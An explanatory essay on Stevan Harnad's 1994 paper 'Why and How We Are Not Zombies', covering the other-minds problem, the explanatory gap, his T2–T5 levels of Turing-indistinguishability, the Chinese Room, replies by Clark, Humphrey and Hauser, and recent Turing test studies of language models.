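# Harnad's "Why and How We Are Not Zombies" and Turing-indistinguishability as evidence of mind

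## The paper and the two problems it starts from

*Why and How We Are Not Zombies* (1994) is a four-page paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad on how far science can explain the mind. Harnad claims that if engineers built a robot that could do everything a person can do, nobody could ever find out whether it felt anything. He adds that the principles that made it work would still bring people as close as they can get to explaining the mind. In this literature, a "zombie" is a being that acts like a conscious creature but feels nothing.

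Harnad published the paper in the second issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 1, pages 164–167). The same issue contained Todd Moody's *Conversations with Zombies* (1994), an independent essay that led to the journal's later symposium on zombies. Readers may also see Harnad's paper dated 1995, the year he put on his web copy. A note there says he presented the paper at a Royal Society press conference on Tuesday 7 February. The note gives no year, but *Visions of a healthier state of mind* (1995), in Times Higher Education, reported on the event that week. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray led the briefing, and the article quotes him and Max Velmans but doesn't mention Harnad. The 1995 date probably comes from this event, since the journal issue was printed earlier.

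Harnad was then in the psychology department at the University of Southampton and had been writing for some years about Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence and what he called the symbol grounding problem. A computer manipulates symbols that people can read as meaning something, and the problem is how those symbols could mean anything to the computer. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, compared the problem to learning what words mean from a dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more words. He left symbols out of the 1994 paper and kept to the question of feeling.

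### Feeling

Harnad writes that in a conscious thing, unlike an unconscious one, "something's home". Something in there has experiences and feelings, and it may also have thoughts, though it need not. If a pinch hurts something inside, in his example, that something is a mind. By this definition, a newborn baby that hurts has a mind, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster has none unless playing chess feels like something to it.

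Harnad later came to prefer the word "feeling" to "consciousness". In *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*, a running commentary on a draft by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he complained that the usual words are ambiguous. "Thought" can mean whatever goes on inside a system to turn inputs into outputs, in which case any computer has thoughts, or it can mean felt thought, in which case nobody knows whether a computer has any. "Feeling" is not ambiguous in this way. A thermostat detects and regulates warmth, but Harnad is interested in whether anything feels warm.

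In 1994 Harnad also warned readers off two topics often discussed under consciousness, self-awareness and intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophers' term for aboutness, as when a belief that it is raining is about the weather. He gave no reasons in that paper, but a footnote in his 1991 paper gives one for intentionality. If a robot announces rain and picks up an umbrella, its internal state is at least *as if* about the rain. Harnad argues that for the state to really be about the rain, there would have to be something it is like for the robot to be in that state. Without the feeling, he thinks, there is no difference between real and as-if aboutness, so aboutness is not a separate problem from feeling.

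Many philosophers would dispute this quick argument. If a state is about rain because rain reliably causes it, then the robot's state is about rain whether or not the robot feels anything. But even if Harnad loses this dispute, his problem with feeling remains. On the causal view, an account of the robot's workings can explain aboutness too, but it still doesn't explain feeling.

Harnad's reason for dropping self-awareness has to be inferred from the commentary on Dennett, where he asks why a frog should feel something when it gets a shock on the foot. That question is the same whether or not the frog has any idea of itself as the one in pain.

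### Other minds, mind and body, and the gap

The other-minds problem is that nobody can observe whether anyone else feels. When a dentist touches a tooth and asks whether it hurts, a patient could in principle wince and say yes without feeling anything. Harnad points out that a brain surgeon is no better placed to tell than the dentist. A doubter can in principle check other scientific evidence in person, but Harnad wrote in 1991 that the only way to check whether another body feels would be to *be* that body.

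Nobody seriously doubts that dental patients feel pain, and Harnad does not ask anyone to. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) took it for granted that other people have minds and asked what happens as we consider things less like ourselves, from other mammals and invertebrates to microorganisms, plants and man-made things. He left open the point at which purely philosophical doubt becomes real uncertainty. The robot in the 1994 paper is hard to place in this range because it behaves like a person but may be as unlike us inside as an appliance.

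The other problem, the mind/body problem, is how a condition of tissue and chemicals could be something that hurts, and why that condition hurts when so many others do not. A chemist can explain what an aspirin does in the body to take away a headache, but that leaves open what the ache was. In the 1991 paper, Harnad imagines a biologist who has described every function of the brain's "pain" system. One could still ask where the pain is in the description, because the same description would fit a creature in which the system ran and nothing hurt.

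The other-minds problem is about what people can know, while the mind/body problem is about what feeling is. Even a perfect pain meter, if one were possible, would only show who feels pain, without explaining why anything does. The 1994 argument depends on a link between the two problems, which is that anyone who claims to be able to identify zombies must explain which physical property distinguishes them.

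The explanatory gap is the part of the mind/body problem that would remain after every other question had been answered. When someone touches a hot pan, heat sets off nerve endings, a signal reaches the spinal cord, muscles contract to pull the hand away, and the brain stores something that makes the person careful next time. If scientists knew every detail of this process, they could explain the jerk of the hand, the cry and the later caution. On Harnad's view, their explanation would work just as well if the burn had not hurt. He argues that pain need not be *felt* even to draw attention to damage, because a mechanism that gave damage signals priority over other signals would do the same thing.

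Harnad wrote in the 1994 paper that the finished theory would explain all the data except one, the existence of consciousness itself. The paper does not use the phrase "explanatory gap", but the philosopher David Chalmers does in a 1996 passage that Cottrell (1999) quotes. Chalmers wrote that any story about physical processes applies equally to him and to his zombie twin, so nothing in the story explains why consciousness arises in his own case. The two men describe much the same gap, but they conceive of zombies differently.

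### Two kinds of zombie

Harnad's zombies act exactly as if they were conscious, and they do so "for a lifetime." By "exactly" he means that nobody can tell them from one of us by anything they do. This definition leaves open what a zombie is made of, and Harnad considers both zombies from another planet and zombies made in a laboratory.

Many philosophers define zombies more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) describes them as "exactly like us in all physical respects but without conscious experiences". The philosopher Robert Kirk uses the word in the same way in *Zapping the Zombies*, and Sepetyi (2021) credits him with introducing the concept in 1974. Chalmers's twin is a zombie of this kind.

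The difference matters when someone proposes a test. A strict zombie is by definition physically identical to a person, so no scan or biopsy could tell them apart. Harnad's zombie can be physically different, so an examiner could cut one open, find silicon or something stranger, and might reasonably hope that this settles whether it has a mind. Harnad therefore has to argue that it would not, which makes his claim easier to attack. His claim is also closer to cases that might actually arise, since nobody is likely to meet an atom-for-atom copy of a person.

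The two kinds of zombie also differ in what they imply for physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If strict zombies are possible, physicalism seems to be false, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this is the main reason many philosophers care about them. Harnad's zombies don't have this implication. If a silicon robot did everything a person does but felt nothing, a physicalist could attribute the lack of feeling to the silicon. An objection to one kind of zombie may therefore not apply to the other.

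Harnad did not always distinguish the two. In his 1991 account of the mind/body problem, the unfeeling creature matched us on every measurement, "both external and internal", which comes close to the strict definition. The 1994 zombie only has to match what we do, though towards the end of the paper Harnad considers adding the neural data. Elsewhere he sorted these requirements into levels, labelled T2 to T5.

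The title of the 1994 paper can mislead, because Harnad doubts that anyone can explain why and how we are not zombies. He does not think that there are zombies among us, and each person knows that they, at least, are not one. When Dennett's side says that there can't be zombies, Harnad replies: "But I agree! All I am asking is how and why not!" A few lines later he is more careful, and writes only that an unfeeling frog with all of a frog's functions may very well be impossible. Harnad (2003) takes the same position in *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, where he says that robots that behave indistinguishably from us can probably feel, but that we can never be sure that they do and can never explain how or why.

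### Turing's test and Harnad's use of it

The idea of judging a mind by its performance, with its physical makeup hidden, goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator in a separate room puts written questions to a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

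One objection Turing took up came from Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that on the extreme form of this view, the only way to know that a *man* thinks is to be that man. Rather than argue about this forever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness but thought nobody had to solve it before answering his question.

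This is the other-minds problem in different terms, and Harnad built on it. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), he rejected the test's party-game format and five-minute limit, arguing that fooling some judges for an evening proves nothing. The candidate must really have a person's abilities, so that no judge could tell the difference in a lifetime. Harnad called this standard Turing indistinguishability and held that it is the only basis anyone has for inferring a mind, in a machine or in another person. In 2001 he divided the standard into an empirical part, that the candidate has the whole capacity, and an intuitive part, that people with minds cannot tell its performance from that of other people with minds.

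Harnad acknowledged that his argument goes beyond Turing's text. He wrote that his 2001 paper is about what follows from Turing's article for research on minds and machines, whatever Turing may have intended. Turing wanted to set the question of consciousness aside, but Harnad thinks the test doesn't test anything without it.

The term "Turing-indistinguishability" comes from these companion papers. In the 1994 text, Harnad describes zombies as "functionally equivalent to and functionally indistinguishable from ourselves", and Turing's name occurs only in the titles of works in the reference list. Harnad himself made the link in 2001, when he used "functional indistinguishability" and "Turing-indistinguishability" for the same thing and cited the zombie paper on why models of the mind face a zombie problem when models of the physical world do not. The word "functional" is still ambiguous.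 In most of the 1994 paper it refers to what a creature can do, but it could also cover the functions of neurons, and an interrogator with a teleprinter would learn nothing about those.

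## The argument, step by step

### Quarks

Harnad begins by comparing other people's feelings to quarks, which are among the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Nobody can see a quark, but physicists accept that quarks exist because their theories need them to predict the results of experiments. Harnad thinks people can't infer feeling in others this way, because everything would look the same if nobody felt anything and we all merely acted as if we did.

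In 1991 Harnad made the same point about superstrings and drew a stronger conclusion. All the evidence that a creature has a mind fits equally well with its only behaving as if it had one, so the claim that it has a mind adds nothing to a theory of what it does.

Part of this is true by definition, since Harnad's zombies do everything we do and so nothing they do can distinguish them from us. A critic could deny that such zombies are possible. If anything that can do all a person does must also feel, then having the full set of human abilities is evidence of feeling. Harnad shows some sympathy for this view later in the paper.

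### Looking inside

Harnad uses two cases to question whether examining a candidate's insides could settle the matter when its behaviour can't. In the first, a creature from another planet screams when someone pinches it, and its insides turn out to be nothing like ours. Harnad asks whether that would convince us that it felt no pain, and whether we would accept the same verdict about ourselves if we were on another planet. In the second, the creature comes from a laboratory on Earth. Many people would find its screams easier to dismiss, but Harnad asks why coming from a laboratory would make a scream fake. Anyone who thinks they can answer must think they know something about what feeling physically is.

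These cases offer only limited support. Each of us knows only that we ourselves feel, and we run on neurons, so a cautious person might reasonably be less sure that a creature without neurons feels. Harnad hasn't shown that this caution is wrong. But it is a guess about which physical differences matter, and he goes on to ask what supports it.

### "Pick a property"

Harnad first assumes that feeling is not an extra force in nature, like gravity or electricity. If it were, every decision to lift an arm would be telekinesis, and the conservation of energy would be in doubt. So feeling must be a property or aspect of the ordinary physical forces, and Harnad is willing to bet that nobody can say which.

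The property may be anatomical, physiological, chemical or functional. Suppose someone picks a brain rhythm in which groups of neurons fire together about forty times a second. Harnad asks how they could ever find out whether the choice was right. They could look for the rhythm in people who report pain, but that would only link the rhythm to the reports, which a zombie would also make.

Harnad then supposes that by some miracle the choice is right, and asks what would make it right. He asks what a creature would lack if it had the rhythm but no feeling. Answering "feeling" is circular. If the answer is something else, such as the ability to combine sights and sounds into one scene, Harnad can ask why a creature couldn't have that ability and still feel nothing. He writes that no one has the faintest inkling of what would count as a satisfactory answer.

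The demand for a check is the other-minds problem again, as Harnad says. The question of what would be missing is harder to avoid, because it applies even to a true theory. But it assumes that a creature with the right property might not feel. Someone who thinks that feeling *is* the property will say that there is no such creature, just as there is no glass of H2O that isn't a glass of water.

### Natural selection

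Harnad next considers natural selection, which he calls "the Blind Watchmaker" after the biologist Richard Dawkins. Survival and reproduction depend on what creatures do, and zombies would do just what we do, so selection couldn't have favored creatures that feel over zombies.

*Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker* (Harnad, 2000) turned this into a challenge for anyone who thinks that consciousness has survival value. They must name the advantage of doing something consciously, describe the mechanism that does it, and explain how the creature would lose the advantage if the same mechanism ran without feeling. An animal with an injured leg benefits from resting it and avoiding whatever caused the injury, but, as with the burnt hand, the mechanism that produces this behavior would help just as much if the animal felt no pain.

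In a footnote, Harnad accepts that an animal gains a lot from reading other minds, such as knowing when another animal is about to attack. But he attributes the gain to picking up the right cues, and he sees no reason why the animal has to feel anything to do that. Harnad had once looked for an adaptive function for feeling himself, but in 1991 he called the search "a complete waste of time" and cited his own 1982 article as an example of the mistake.

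In the leg example, Harnad takes away the feeling and leaves the whole mechanism in place, which makes the unfeeling animal close to a zombie in the strict sense. If pain is part of the mechanism, nobody can remove the pain and keep the whole mechanism, and animals that evolved the mechanism evolved pain with it. So the argument from natural selection adds no independent evidence that feeling is superfluous. Biologists, instead of brain scientists, now have to say what would be missing without it.

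### Reverse engineering

Harnad thinks scientists can still study the mind. He points out that a zombie is easy to imagine, but building one would require solving many hard scientific problems. Ordinary engineers apply physics to design bridges, ovens and planes, while reverse engineers start with something that already works and try to find out how. Evolution has already built us, so researchers have to work out what gives us our abilities by making something that has them too.

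An engineer can reproduce one small ability, such as playing chess, in many different ways, most of which have nothing to do with how people do it. Harnad expects fewer designs to work as the list of abilities grows toward everything a person can do. In 1991 he compared small models of the mind to laws of motion that apply only to some motions of some objects in some situations. A physicist could make up infinitely many wrong laws of this kind, and most of them could not be extended to everything else that moves.

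Several theories can fit the same data, a problem that philosophers of science call underdetermination, and it may never go away completely. Even two finished theories might explain everything equally well. Harnad doesn't think choosing the simpler one would necessarily help, because the world may not be as simple as it could have been. If several very different robots all succeeded, researchers might have to compare them with the brain, though he doubts this will be necessary.

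Harnad doesn't find this very troubling in physics. A physicist can't answer the objection that a perfect theory shows only that the world behaves *as if* the theory were true, but doesn't need to, since nobody has another way of looking at the world that could reveal the difference. With minds, each of us does have another source of information, our own experience. A robot that feels would know that anyone who denied it was wrong.

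At the end of the work, researchers would have a theory that predicts everything a person does. Harnad again uses quarks as a contrast. Without quarks in their theory, physicists could no longer predict the data, but the theory of the robot would make the same predictions whether or not anyone supposed that the robot felt. It would therefore leave out the fact that we feel.

### Does full human capacity exclude zombies?

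Harnad doubts that anyone will need the brain data because he thinks producing all our abilities is probably demanding enough to rule out every candidate that doesn't feel. This is in tension with his claim that we can never know whether a candidate feels. The two views are consistent, since people can expect things they can't check, but he still needs a reason for his expectation.

Narrowing the number of possible designs isn't enough to show that the surviving robot feels. If the only design left were the brain's own, the robot would presumably feel. But Harnad allows that several designs may remain, just as horseshoe crabs, mammals and the photocell at a bank all detect light in different ways, and a robot built to one of those designs might not feel.

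Harnad's reason in 1994 is that natural selection, like an engineer, had only abilities to work with, and it produced creatures that feel. In the 2000 chapter, he considers the possibility that mindless designs could have all our abilities and that something about our bodies happened to rule them out. He thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence and finds it "more plausible" that the abilities themselves rule out mindless designs.

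This gives Harnad some support, but not much. It shows that feeling could appear without being selected for directly. But people and other vertebrates inherited their nerve cells from common ancestors. If feeling depends on something in those cells, evolution would have kept producing creatures that feel as long as it built them from such cells, and the only coincidence would be that it started with suitable material. A silicon robot with all our abilities could then still feel nothing.

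Harnad supposes that a frog feels a shock to its foot. If it does, then feeling appeared in animals far short of human abilities, so full human capacity can't be what kept them from being zombies. That capacity might still be sufficient for feeling, but as far as anyone knows, it has evolved only once, in a lineage that probably already had feeling.

Harnad is tentative about this expectation. In the last paragraph of the 1994 paper, he writes that it may be safe to assume that consciousness comes with the abilities, then adds "maybe not".

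### Clark's identity view

One possible answer to the question of what a creature with the right property would lack is that no creature could have that property and lack experience. Thomas Clark gave this answer to Chalmers in *Function and Phenomenology* (1995), but it also applies to Harnad. Clark thinks the explanatory gap comes from describing experience as something that "arises from" or "accompanies" brain processes, which naturally leads people to ask why it arises from some processes and not others. He proposes that experience is identical to certain functions, the ones that represent information about the world and the body and use it to control behaviour. Anyone who starts by supposing that a creature could have these functions without experience has already assumed that his view is false.

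He argues for the identity mainly on the methodological ground that investigators shouldn't add anything new to their picture of nature until they have to. The identity also explains some otherwise puzzling facts. For example, the relations among the colours we see roughly match the relations among states of the brain's colour system, as one would expect if they are the same thing. On this view, pain is private because a person partly consists of their own pain and nobody else does.

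Clark sees that someone could still ask why being a set of functions should be the same as having experiences. He denies that part of what the questioner wants explained exists. He argues that red has no inner essence beyond its place among the other colours, and that people in a world where everything was red wouldn't experience red as a colour at all. In his view, the remaining task is to find out empirically which functions are the conscious ones, and any artificial system that had them would be conscious too.

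In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers classes Clark among the materialists who accept that experience and function are different concepts, unlike Dennett, who denies that there is anything to explain beyond function. He objects that the identity Clark proposes has to be accepted as a brute fact, unlike any other identity in science above the level of fundamental physics. Anyone who understands the word "gene" and knows what DNA does can work out that DNA carries the genes, but nobody can work out in this way that a brain process hurts. He adds that the gap doesn't depend on the words "arises from", because one can just as well ask why certain physical systems are conscious.

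In the 2000 chapter, Harnad accepts that a feeling and a brain state are in some sense the same thing, but says we can't understand how. He takes his explanation of why we can't from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. When people learn that water is H2O, they swap one way of picturing water for another. But a feeling is itself an appearance, and a brain state gives people no new appearance to put in its place.

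This concession weakens Harnad's argument more than he acknowledges. If pain is a brain process, it has all the effects of that process without being an extra force, and evolution selected it along with the process. Harnad therefore can't claim that pain does nothing, though he can still say that nobody understands why the process hurts.

Clark's proposed identity also depends on his claim that red has no inner essence, which many people will find hard to believe. He later took a different approach in *Locating Consciousness* (2019), arguing that experience can't be objectified at all. On this view, sensory qualities are the terms in which we represent the world, so we shouldn't expect to find them among the things we represent.

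### Humphrey and Harnad

In 2000, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a proposal on the same question by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, along with a set of commentaries. Humphrey (2000) agreed that simply equating mental states with brain states isn't enough. Scientists might one day use brain scans to predict every mental state and still have no idea why the two go together. He compared the problem to an equation in physics, in which both sides must have the same dimensions. We can believe that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, because both are people, but not that Mark Twain is Midsummer Day. Humphrey therefore tried to redescribe sensations and brain states as the same kind of thing.

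Humphrey redescribed sensation as something we do. In his account, someone who feels pain in a hand is issuing a response directed at the hand, and the feeling is their awareness of that response. He traced this back to an amoeba-like animal that wriggled one way when salt touched it and another way when red light fell on it. Its descendants kept track of what was happening to them by monitoring their own commands to wriggle. Eventually the wriggles stopped being useful, and the commands ran in a loop inside the brain instead of reaching the skin. Humphrey thinks the loop feeds back on itself, which stretches out the present moment and gives sensations their richness.

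Harnad (2000), in *Correlation vs. Causality*, objected that a correlation is not a causal explanation, even if it matches every feeling to a molecule. He compared such a correlation to forecasting the weather perfectly without any theory of meteorology. Humphrey had pointed to lightning, which scientists first linked with electrical discharge and then explained. Harnad replied that instruments can detect both the flash and the discharge. Instruments can also detect brain activity and the behaviour of someone in pain, and a causal theory can connect the two. But the felt pain is not an observation of this kind.

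Harnad then went through Humphrey's evolutionary story and asked at each stage why the animal had to feel anything. Where the animal reacts to harm with an "ow!", he said that the story needed only the reaction, and that Humphrey had used the word to bring in feeling without justifying it. He wrote that he could easily build a self-sustaining loop that fitted Humphrey's description, and asked whether it would be conscious too.

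Humphrey, in *In Reply*, defended functionalism without reservation. He argued that once there is a functional account of everything that distinguishes a person having a red sensation, nothing is left to explain. He admitted that his own account was unfinished, especially the idea that a subject is the "author" of its sensations. But he complained that Harnad's position "makes no predictions" and "generates no tests", since Harnad would not accept anything a machine did as evidence that the theory had worked. Humphrey compared Harnad to the churchmen who said that God had only made life look as if natural selection had designed it.

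In an answer appended to his commentary, Harnad said that tests can show whether a machine has the right functions but not why having them feels like anything. He thought the comparison with Darwin's critics was backwards, because feelings are real, not as-if. He also called himself a functionalist about everything we can do, and promised to add feelings to the theory as soon as there was a functional need for them.

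Humphrey is right that Harnad offers no test for feeling, but Harnad would agree, because he argues that there can't be one. The promise is a bigger problem. Harnad counts feelings as functional only if they do something the mechanism couldn't do without them, and he has already ruled that out as telekinesis, so no theory could meet his condition. But Humphrey doesn't explain why authorship should feel like anything either. He writes that "to feel just is to be the author of a certain kind of response", which is another identity claim, and Harnad can ask the same question about it that Chalmers asked about Clark's.

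## How much must be indistinguishable: words, behaviour or brain

Harnad's hope that full human capacity rules out zombies depends on what "full" covers. A machine might match people only in what it writes, in everything it does, or in its internal workings as well. In 1991 Harnad called the tests for these three levels the TT (Turing Test), the TTT (Total Turing Test) and the TTTT (Total Total Turing Test). In his 2001 paper he called them T2, T3 and T4, put T5 above them, and added a bottom level, t1 ("t" for "toy"), for partial models.

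### The five levels

| Level | What the candidate matches | What would still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Part of what people can do, such as playing chess | Asking it to do anything else |
| T2 | Everything people can do in writing, for a lifetime | Handing it an object |
| T3 | Everything people can do in the world, writing included | Opening it up |
| T4 | Internal workings too, closely enough for surgeons to swap parts between it and a person | Analysing its materials |
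| T5 | Every physical property, down to the electrons | Nothing physical |

Harnad calls T2 the "pen-pal" version. The candidate must keep up a lifelong correspondence with many people, as a real pen-pal could. It need not be a computer, but people must have built it. The test is meant to check a theory of how minds work, and testing a creature that nobody designed wouldn't do that.

The line between T3 and T4 is blurred. Harnad is inclined to count blushing and widening pupils under T3 because they are visible from outside, while brain waves and bleeding when cut belong to T4.

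Each higher level leaves fewer workable designs, but Harnad stops at T3 because T4 would require matching every detail of the brain. He is sure that some of those details are essential to having a mind and that others are not, and he thinks nobody can tell which are which.

Harnad has two reasons for not stopping at T2, one of which is the symbol grounding problem. In 1991 he found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" without ever having encountered one. He expected that anything able to pass T2 would need the abilities of a T3 robot, even if nobody tested them. He pointed out that many species perceive and handle things without language, while no known species has language without those abilities. This shows the order in which evolution produced them, but an engineer might produce language some other way.

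### The Chinese Room

Harnad's other reason is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle supposed that a computer program could pass the pen-pal test in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He could run the program himself, following its rules for answering one set of shapes with another, and satisfy his Chinese correspondents without understanding a word. He argued that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make a computer understand it either.

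Harnad calls this "Searle's periscope" and sees it as a rare way around the other-minds problem. Normally only the candidate itself can know whether it has a mind. But people who think a mind is a running program also think the hardware makes no difference. On their view, Searle should have any mind the computer has when he follows the same rules, and he can report whether he does.

Some defenders of artificial intelligence replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the room. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and carry the whole system in his head. Others then suggested that his head would contain a second mind that does understand Chinese. Harnad admits that this is logically possible and that Searle's argument is not a proof, but he finds it hard to believe that learning rules for meaningless symbols could give anyone a second mind.

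Searle's periscope doesn't work on a robot. In 1991 Harnad asked how Searle could stand in for a machine that seems to see. If Searle receives only the symbols that come out of its camera, he isn't doing everything the machine does, but if he looks at the objects himself, he sees them and so can't report that seeing is absent.

In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, a reply to Harnad, the philosopher Hauser (1993) suggested that Searle's eyes might turn light into signals without his consciously seeing anything, as seems to happen in blindsight. People with this condition, which results from certain brain injuries, can answer questions about objects in front of them while reporting that they see nothing. Hauser concluded that Searle's argument works against both T2 and T3 or against neither. If unconscious seeing is real seeing, Searle may unconsciously understand Chinese. If it isn't, Searle can do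 the robot's job without seeing, just as he did the computer's without understanding.

In 2001 Harnad replied that Searle's method applies only to a program that could run on any hardware, and that a T3 robot needs a body. Harnad didn't discuss blindsight, but his general point still holds. Searle's eyes are not the robot's camera, so whether or not Searle sees, his experience is not evidence about the robot's.

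This immunity, however, is not evidence that the robot has a mind. Searle can't show that it is mindless because he can't become it, and he couldn't become it even if it were mindless. By Harnad's account, a light sensor is enough to block Searle's argument. Adding one to a program that understands nothing would therefore block the argument without giving the program any understanding.

### Nine friends

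To show that T3 is enough, Harnad imagines nine candidates at the end of all research. Three pass T3 but are plainly different inside. Three pass T4 but are made of synthetic materials. The last three pass T5 and differ only in which final theory of physics their designers believed. One of those theories includes quarks that nobody could ever observe, and the others don't. You have been friends with all nine for forty years, and today you learn that they are man-made. All of them cry when you hurt them, though three don't bleed and three bleed the wrong kind of blood. Harnad asks which of them should lose their civil rights.

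Harnad thinks none of the candidates should lose their rights, and most readers will probably agree. Nobody would take away a friend's rights because of a designer's opinion about quarks, and Harnad thinks the differences between T3, T4 and T5 matter just as little.

But people's answers to a question about rights reflect caution as well as belief. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that the T3 friends felt anything might still refuse to take away their rights, because doing so would be a terrible wrong if they did feel. Harnad mentions this asymmetry in a footnote about a lifelong T2 pen-pal that turns out to be a computer. He expects people to balk at unplugging it even if they accept Searle's argument, and even if its code moves to a different computer every day. Since people would also want to spare a pure program, which Harnad thinks has no mind, their wish to spare the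 T3 robots can't show that those robots have one.

### What brains can add

Harnad argued in 2003 that researchers learn which brain activity goes with feeling by asking people what they feel, so a sceptic who trusts only candidates with the right brains is still relying on behaviour. Brain weight, for example, can't matter much, because people with very small brains still feel a pinch. Anyone trying to find the brain's essential properties would have to watch what altered brains did. In 2001 Harnad had given the example of a patient who seems brain-dead except for one active spot. A doctor could take the spot as a sign of consciousness if earlier patients with the same sign had woken up and repeated what people had said at the bedside.

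Harnad is right that brain signs count as evidence of a mind because of their link to behaviour, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is equally good evidence in something without a brain. Every patient who woke up and gave a report had a human brain, so we can't tell from these cases how far to trust the same words from a machine without one.

In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, the philosophers Flanagan and Polger (1995) also deny that a matching brain would settle whether a creature is conscious. They discuss a "Brainy-Turing-Test", which a candidate passes if its behaviour and nervous system both match ours. They say that passing is not sufficient for consciousness, because a creature could say "red" in the usual brain state and experience nothing. They say it isn't necessary either, because artificial hearts and kidneys are possible and artificial brains may be too.

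A footnote limits the claim about sufficiency. Anyone who holds that mental states *are* brain states will deny that two brains could be in the same state with only one of them conscious. For that person, T5 is the only level at which a duplicate certainly feels.

The comparison with hearts works better against T5 than against T4, since an artificial brain that worked just as ours does would pass T4. The comparison doesn't show that T3 is enough. Harnad himself explained in 2003 that hearts are an easier case, because once an artificial heart does everything a heart does, no one can still ask whether it is really a heart, while people can still ask whether a robot feels.

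### Hauser's other objections

In 1991 Harnad wrote that he had "no evidence" that anyone else had a mind, yet recommended T3 as a better test than T2. Hauser asked how one test could be better than another if neither provides any evidence. He argued that passing any useful test must make it more probable that the candidate has the property being tested for.

Harnad answered that T3 is a better target for engineers and better at catching failures, because a robot can fail the test in more ways than a pen-pal can. He added that although nobody can have positive evidence of another mind, a candidate's being distinguishable could count as evidence that it lacks one.

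This last step implies Hauser's point. Suppose you give a robot a 20 per cent chance of feeling, think it equally likely to pass or fail T3, and would lower your estimate to 10 per cent if it failed. Then you must raise your estimate to 30 per cent if it passes, because your current estimate must be the average of the two. Anyone who counts failing as evidence against a mind must therefore count passing as evidence for one. Harnad would do better to drop the "no evidence" claim and keep a narrower one, that T3 can't distinguish a robot that feels from a zombie that passes just as well, which is all the 1994 paper's argument requires.

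Hauser also posed a dilemma about grounding. If language depends on bodily abilities, then a machine that passes T2 must already have them, and T3 is unnecessary. If language doesn't depend on them, then T3 is a bad test of language. Harnad replied that T2 might reveal these abilities indirectly, but anyone building a T2 machine would still have to give it those abilities. He accepts T2 as a basis for inferring a mind unless a pure program passes, which he thinks would have no mind, for Searle's reason.

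Harnad's position is consistent, as he says, but it makes T3 less important as a test. If he is right about grounding, a lifelong pen-pal would be about as convincing as a robot. If he is wrong, the case for T3 rests on the Chinese Room, and Hauser rejects that argument too. Hauser points out that no human could run such a program by hand fast enough to keep up a conversation, or even a correspondence. He also doubts that anyone knows what it would feel like to memorise the rules and converse fluently by them, and such a person might well feel that they understood the language.

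Hauser's remaining complaint is that T3 is too strict. Harnad had said that the test "just amounts to calling a spade a spade", because people already judge one another by what they do. Hauser answered, "It's more like calling a steam shovel a spade!" People don't check whether Fido can do everything a human adult can before saying that he wants to go out. Fido would fail T3, and so would someone who is blind or paralysed.

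Harnad answers this outside the list of replies to Hauser. In 1991 he said modellers should capture the normal case before the exceptions. In 2001 he allowed that each species could have its own set of levels, so a robot mouse would have to match a mouse. He also wrote that he thinks all animals with nervous tissue have minds, and is a vegetarian for that reason.

These answers work if passing T3 is a sufficient but not necessary sign of a mind, since a blind person or a dog can fail it and still have one. But then so can a robot, and an unfamiliar kind of machine has no natural species to be compared with. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who uses T3 to deny that today's machines have minds.

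Hauser concluded that people should stop treating private experience as the final authority on minds, since doing so leads to scepticism about everyone else. This conclusion goes further than his objections require, because someone could agree with him that behaviour is strong evidence and with Harnad that feeling is more than behaviour.

### Language models

In 2001 Harnad wrote that every model of the mind was still at t1 and would be for the foreseeable future. Language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing, have since come much closer to T2. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) includes a long dialogue with one such model, GPT-4. Harnad told it that it had the "doing" side of language to an astounding extent but did not understand, because it had no direct contact with what its words refer to and because it did not feel. He says it feels like something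 to understand that the cat is on the mat.

He also admits that nobody fully understands how ChatGPT does so well. He guesses that language itself, at such a scale, contains regularities that help, and that the model relies on the grounding of the people who wrote the text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that these models get around the grounding problem without solving it. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" over whether the models understand what they read and write.

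On Harnad's principles, Searle's argument applies to a language model, since a person could in theory do its arithmetic by hand. The argument still applies if the model can process photographs. Harnad thought in 2001 that a mere computer could not handle a photograph enclosed with a letter, but an uploaded photograph reaches the model as numbers, and Searle could work through those too without seeing the picture.

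The models are also evidence against Harnad's earlier expectation that a machine could not talk sensibly about objects without having encountered any. The strength of that evidence depends on how close they come to passing a lifelong T2.

### Five minutes and a lifetime

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each interrogator exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36 per cent without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, in 23 per cent.

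If the machine were strictly indistinguishable from a human, it would score 50 per cent, not 73. Interrogators who pick the machine as the human that often are detecting a difference and misreading it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that when interrogators do worse than chance, something is wrong with the experiment.

Jones and Bergen also ran 396 fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 with a persona still passed, and that interrogators identified it correctly in 41 per cent of games.

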